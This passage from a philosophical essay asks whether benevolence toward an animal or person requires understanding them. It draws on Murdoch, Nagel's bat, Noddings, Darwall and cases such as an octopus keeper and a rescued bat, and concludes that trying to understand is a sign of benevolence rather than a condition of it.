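But Murdoch also describes looking out of a window, anxious and brooding over some injury to her pride, when she suddenly notices a hovering kestrel and for a moment thinks of nothing else. She writes that people can take pleasure in the "sheer alien pointless independent existence" of animals, birds, stones and trees. She can attend to the kestrel in this way without knowing what hovering is like or what the bird values, but she has to stop thinking about herself.

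The keeper can pay this kind of attention, and she may have done so during the two weeks she spent watching stones go up and down. In a way, she can ask Weil's question too, since people ask it before they know the answer. Attention alone isn't benevolence, because Murdoch paid attention to the kestrel without wanting anything *for* it. But a helper can pay close attention to a creature she hardly understands.

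### Care that arrives

Suppose a man tries to care for a sick friend by visiting her, but wears her out with three hours of cheerful conversation. Nel Noddings argued in *Caring* (1984) that a caring relation exists only if one person cares and the other recognises it. Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, similarly argues that care is complete only when the other person receives it as care.

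Noddings and Kittay are right that a carer shouldn't judge her care only by her own intentions. To find out whether it is reaching the other person, she needs enough predictive understanding to tell relief from exhaustion. The visitor could have noticed that his friend had closed her eyes.

If benevolence required the recipient to recognise it, though, the octopus would need some understanding of its keeper. In a 2010 experiment, giant Pacific octopuses learned to tell a person who fed them from one who touched them with a bristly stick. But an octopus can know who brings the food without recognising that she cares. A newborn baby can't recognise care either, nor can a patient under anaesthetic, yet few people would deny that a nurse who keeps the patient warm is benevolent. Noddings can say that the nurse cares, although the relation between them is incomplete. That seems right, but it doesn't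 help the critic, because benevolence is a motive, and the nurse can have it even if her patient never recognises it.

Lori Gruen developed her idea of "entangled empathy" with animals in mind and set it out in a 2015 book of that name. She asks people to move between the animal's point of view and their own, keeping track of the differences so they don't mistake their own feelings for the animal's. They also have to learn how its species lives and what has happened to this particular animal. This takes some of each of the three kinds of understanding. It works best with animals like the chimpanzees Gruen has known, whose facial expressions and friendships people can partly follow. An octopus's keeper could learn about the species and the individual's history but would have trouble taking its point of view.

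Fox made similar demands in 1984. He thought that empathy, unlike sympathy, includes objective knowledge of the animal, and that a stockman who can "think like a pig" usually does a better job. He is probably right that such a stockman does more good for his pigs, which is beneficence. But a stockman who can't think like a pig may want just as much for his pigs to be well, and so be just as benevolent.

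### A bat in a shoebox

On a cold morning, a man finds a small bat on his garage floor. He puts on gloves, lifts it into a shoebox with a cloth, fills a bottle top with water for it and phones a bat rescue group. He wants the bat to live, for the bat's sake.

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) explains why this man can't know much about the bat's life from the inside. Many bats navigate by making high-pitched calls and listening to the echoes, which is unlike any sense people ordinarily use. The man could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. But Nagel argued that this would only tell him what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

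If benevolence required fully understanding what another creature's experience is like, nobody could be benevolent to a bat. Some people couldn't be benevolent to each other either, since Nagel thought that he couldn't know what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth, and that such a person couldn't know what his was like.

The critic could accept this result and say that the man feels something else, such as a general respect for nature, since ordinary words sometimes cover less than people thought. But suppose his neighbour would have rescued the bat only to show it to his children. Both men know equally little about echolocation, but only the first man wants the bat to recover for its own sake. The critic needs a name for that difference, and "benevolence" is the obvious one. The case therefore counts heavily against any version of the objection that requires full experiential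 understanding.

It counts much less against a modest version. Nagel thought we can reasonably believe that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, although we can't conceive of exactly how these feel to a bat. The man with the shoebox supposes that the bat may be thirsty, and the critic could say this makes his concern a concern for the bat.

The COMPASS Project's paper on compassion quotes a similar disagreement. Nancy Snow argues that people who feel compassion recognise the other's suffering as a kind they might undergo too. Martha Nussbaum denies that this recognition is necessary, though she accepts that it often helps people see that someone else's distress matters. Nussbaum's view fits the bat better. If an infection had ruined the bat's hearing, the man could feel sorry that it would never navigate by echo again, a loss he could never suffer himself.

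Nussbaum does think that compassion involves judging that the loss is serious for whoever suffers it, which is why we don't pity someone for losing a toothbrush. To judge that deafness is serious for a bat, the man has to know that a bat that can't hear echoes will probably starve. He can learn this prediction from the rescue group.

Some Buddhist thinkers hold that compassion for all sentient beings comes from recognising that there is no real distinction between oneself and others. On this view, one doesn't need to imagine a bat's experience to have compassion for it. The critic can't easily accept this, because the critic's definition of benevolence requires a distinction between oneself and the other.

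### Wanting whatever is good for it

The parents of a newborn want her to have a good life before they know whether she will love sailing or mathematics. They want whatever turns out to be good for her. The keeper can want the same for her octopus, and her defenders would say that this makes her motive fully benevolent, even though she doesn't fully know what is good for the animal.

The critic may reply that such a wish is empty, since someone could equally want whatever is good for a pebble. But nothing is good for a pebble, and the keeper supposes that some things are good for her octopus. Her wish also changes what she does. She takes the lamp away when she thinks it bothers the octopus, and would bring it back if she learned that the octopus needed the warmth. The critic would have a much better case if no evidence about the octopus could change how she treated it.

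Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) supports the keeper's defenders. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, most philosophers had assumed that a person's welfare is what is good from her own point of view. Darwall instead starts from what anyone who cared about her *should* want for her sake. Dye's review, also titled *Welfare and Rational Care*, stresses that this gives reasons that aren't specific to the person herself. The keeper can therefore have a reason to want the dark for her octopus without sharing the octopus's point of view.

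If caring about an octopus just meant wanting its welfare, Darwall's explanation of welfare would be circular. So he must hold that the keeper can care about the octopus before she has any account of its welfare. She values the octopus itself, and this is why it matters to her how its life goes. If Darwall is right, the critic is wrong to say that she must know what its good is before she can care.

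But the critic can point to the word "should" in Darwall's definition. What the keeper should want depends on what octopuses are like, and she can't learn that by caring. If the lamp was keeping the water warm, she wanted the wrong thing for the octopus, however much she cared.

The keeper also can't make sure she wants what is good for the octopus by going along with its choices. Joseph Raz, in *Darwall on Rational Care*, agrees with Darwall that a good life isn't necessarily the life someone thinks is good for them, and needn't consist in getting what they want. Wolf (2006), in *Deconstructing welfare*, notes that Darwall offers two accounts of human welfare, a metaethical one about what welfare is and a normative one about what makes a life go well, and that he considers them logically independent. The keeper could therefore accept Darwall's definition of welfare and still not know whether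 an octopus is better off in the dark.

Darwall's theory suggests that the keeper can be benevolent without understanding the octopus, but it gives her no reason to expect that she will do the octopus much good.

### Leaving the porch light on

Suppose a widower asks his neighbour to leave her porch light on all night. She doesn't know why he wants this, and she doesn't ask. By leaving it on anyway, she respects a part of his life that she doesn't understand, whereas demanding a good reason first would have treated his wish as needing her approval. A nurse could show the same respect by bringing a saucer of mud to a patient who wants one, but if she doesn't know why the patient wants it, she might bring the wrong kind.

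People also defer to others out of indifference. A neighbour who says "suit yourself" and turns the light on hasn't shown the widower any kindness. Both neighbours leave the light on, so he may not be able to tell them apart until something goes wrong. If the bulb blows one night, the kind neighbour will go out to change it.

The keeper's deference to her octopus could be either of these. We can more easily believe that she cares if she follows its choices even when they create problems for her, for example by keeping the tank dark although this disappoints her visitors.

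A helper who thinks she understands may also do more harm than one who knows that she doesn't. The Brambell Committee's members sympathised with hens but chose the wrong floor for them, and the facilitators who typed for autistic people were sure they knew what their partners wanted to say. In 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments on whether people understand others better when they try to take their perspective. Some of the experiments asked people to judge emotions from faces or predict what their spouses would like. Trying to take the other person's perspective sometimes made people more confident but didn't reliably make them more accurate, whereas talking to the other person did.

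These people were trying to understand other people, in some cases their own spouses. Someone who tries to take an octopus's perspective will probably do worse, and can't talk to it afterwards.

Sharing another's feelings can also be hard to bear. Fox observed that farmers, laboratory technicians and animal shelter staff often blunt their empathy because they look after animals they will have to kill. If a person's benevolence depended on feeling what the animals feel, it might fail where animals most need it. A shelter worker who has stopped imagining the dogs' fear may still give up her lunch break to sit with one of them.

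### Trying to understand

A compromise is that a benevolent person has to *try* to understand the other, but doesn't have to succeed. The COMPASS Project describes compassion in roughly this way, saying that it involves trying to see how others view the world and what they need, without imposing one's own ideas on them. Kant also expected people to make an effort. Baron and Fahmy explain that he thought people have a duty to visit the poor, the sick and imprisoned debtors, even though they may find the visits painful. He wanted them to develop their sympathy and use it to help others sensibly, without letting it overwhelm them.

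On this view, the man with the shoebox is benevolent if he asks the rescue group what bats need. The keeper is benevolent too, because she spent all those evenings with the lit and dark dens. A keeper who never looked into the tank would not be benevolent, even if an automatic feeder kept her octopus healthy.

But people are often kind without trying to understand the person they help. A passer-by who jumps into a canal to save a drowning stranger hasn't tried to find out what the stranger values, and it would be absurd to ask him to. He already knows that drowning people almost always want to get out. So the compromise would have to apply only where the helper doesn't yet know enough to help.

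It also has to specify what the helper should try to understand. People can't seriously try to do what they believe is impossible, so a keeper who agrees with Nagel can't seriously try to learn exactly what it is like to have an arm that detects light. But she can try to find out what the octopus does under a red bulb, or what it might get from its wall of stones.

Effort alone doesn't prevent mistakes. The facilitators tried hard to understand their partners, but they didn't check whether the words came from their partners or from themselves. So the compromise has to require the helper to look for evidence against her own interpretation. Many kind people never think of doing that, and it seems harsh to say they aren't benevolent.

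Trying to understand someone can also be unkind. A grieving man may want his friends to play cards with him and stop asking how he feels. Wild octopuses might be much better off if curious people never opened their dens to look inside. A helper who insists on understanding in such cases may be satisfying her own curiosity.

These problems suggest that the effort is usually a sign of benevolence, not part of it. Someone who wants another creature to do well will generally try to find out how to help it, as long as finding out seems likely to help and doesn't do more harm than good. If the keeper could check with a cheap thermometer whether the lamp was warming the water and never did, it would be hard to believe she wanted the octopus to be well. But if she could learn what it wanted only by cutting it open, it would be kinder not to find out.
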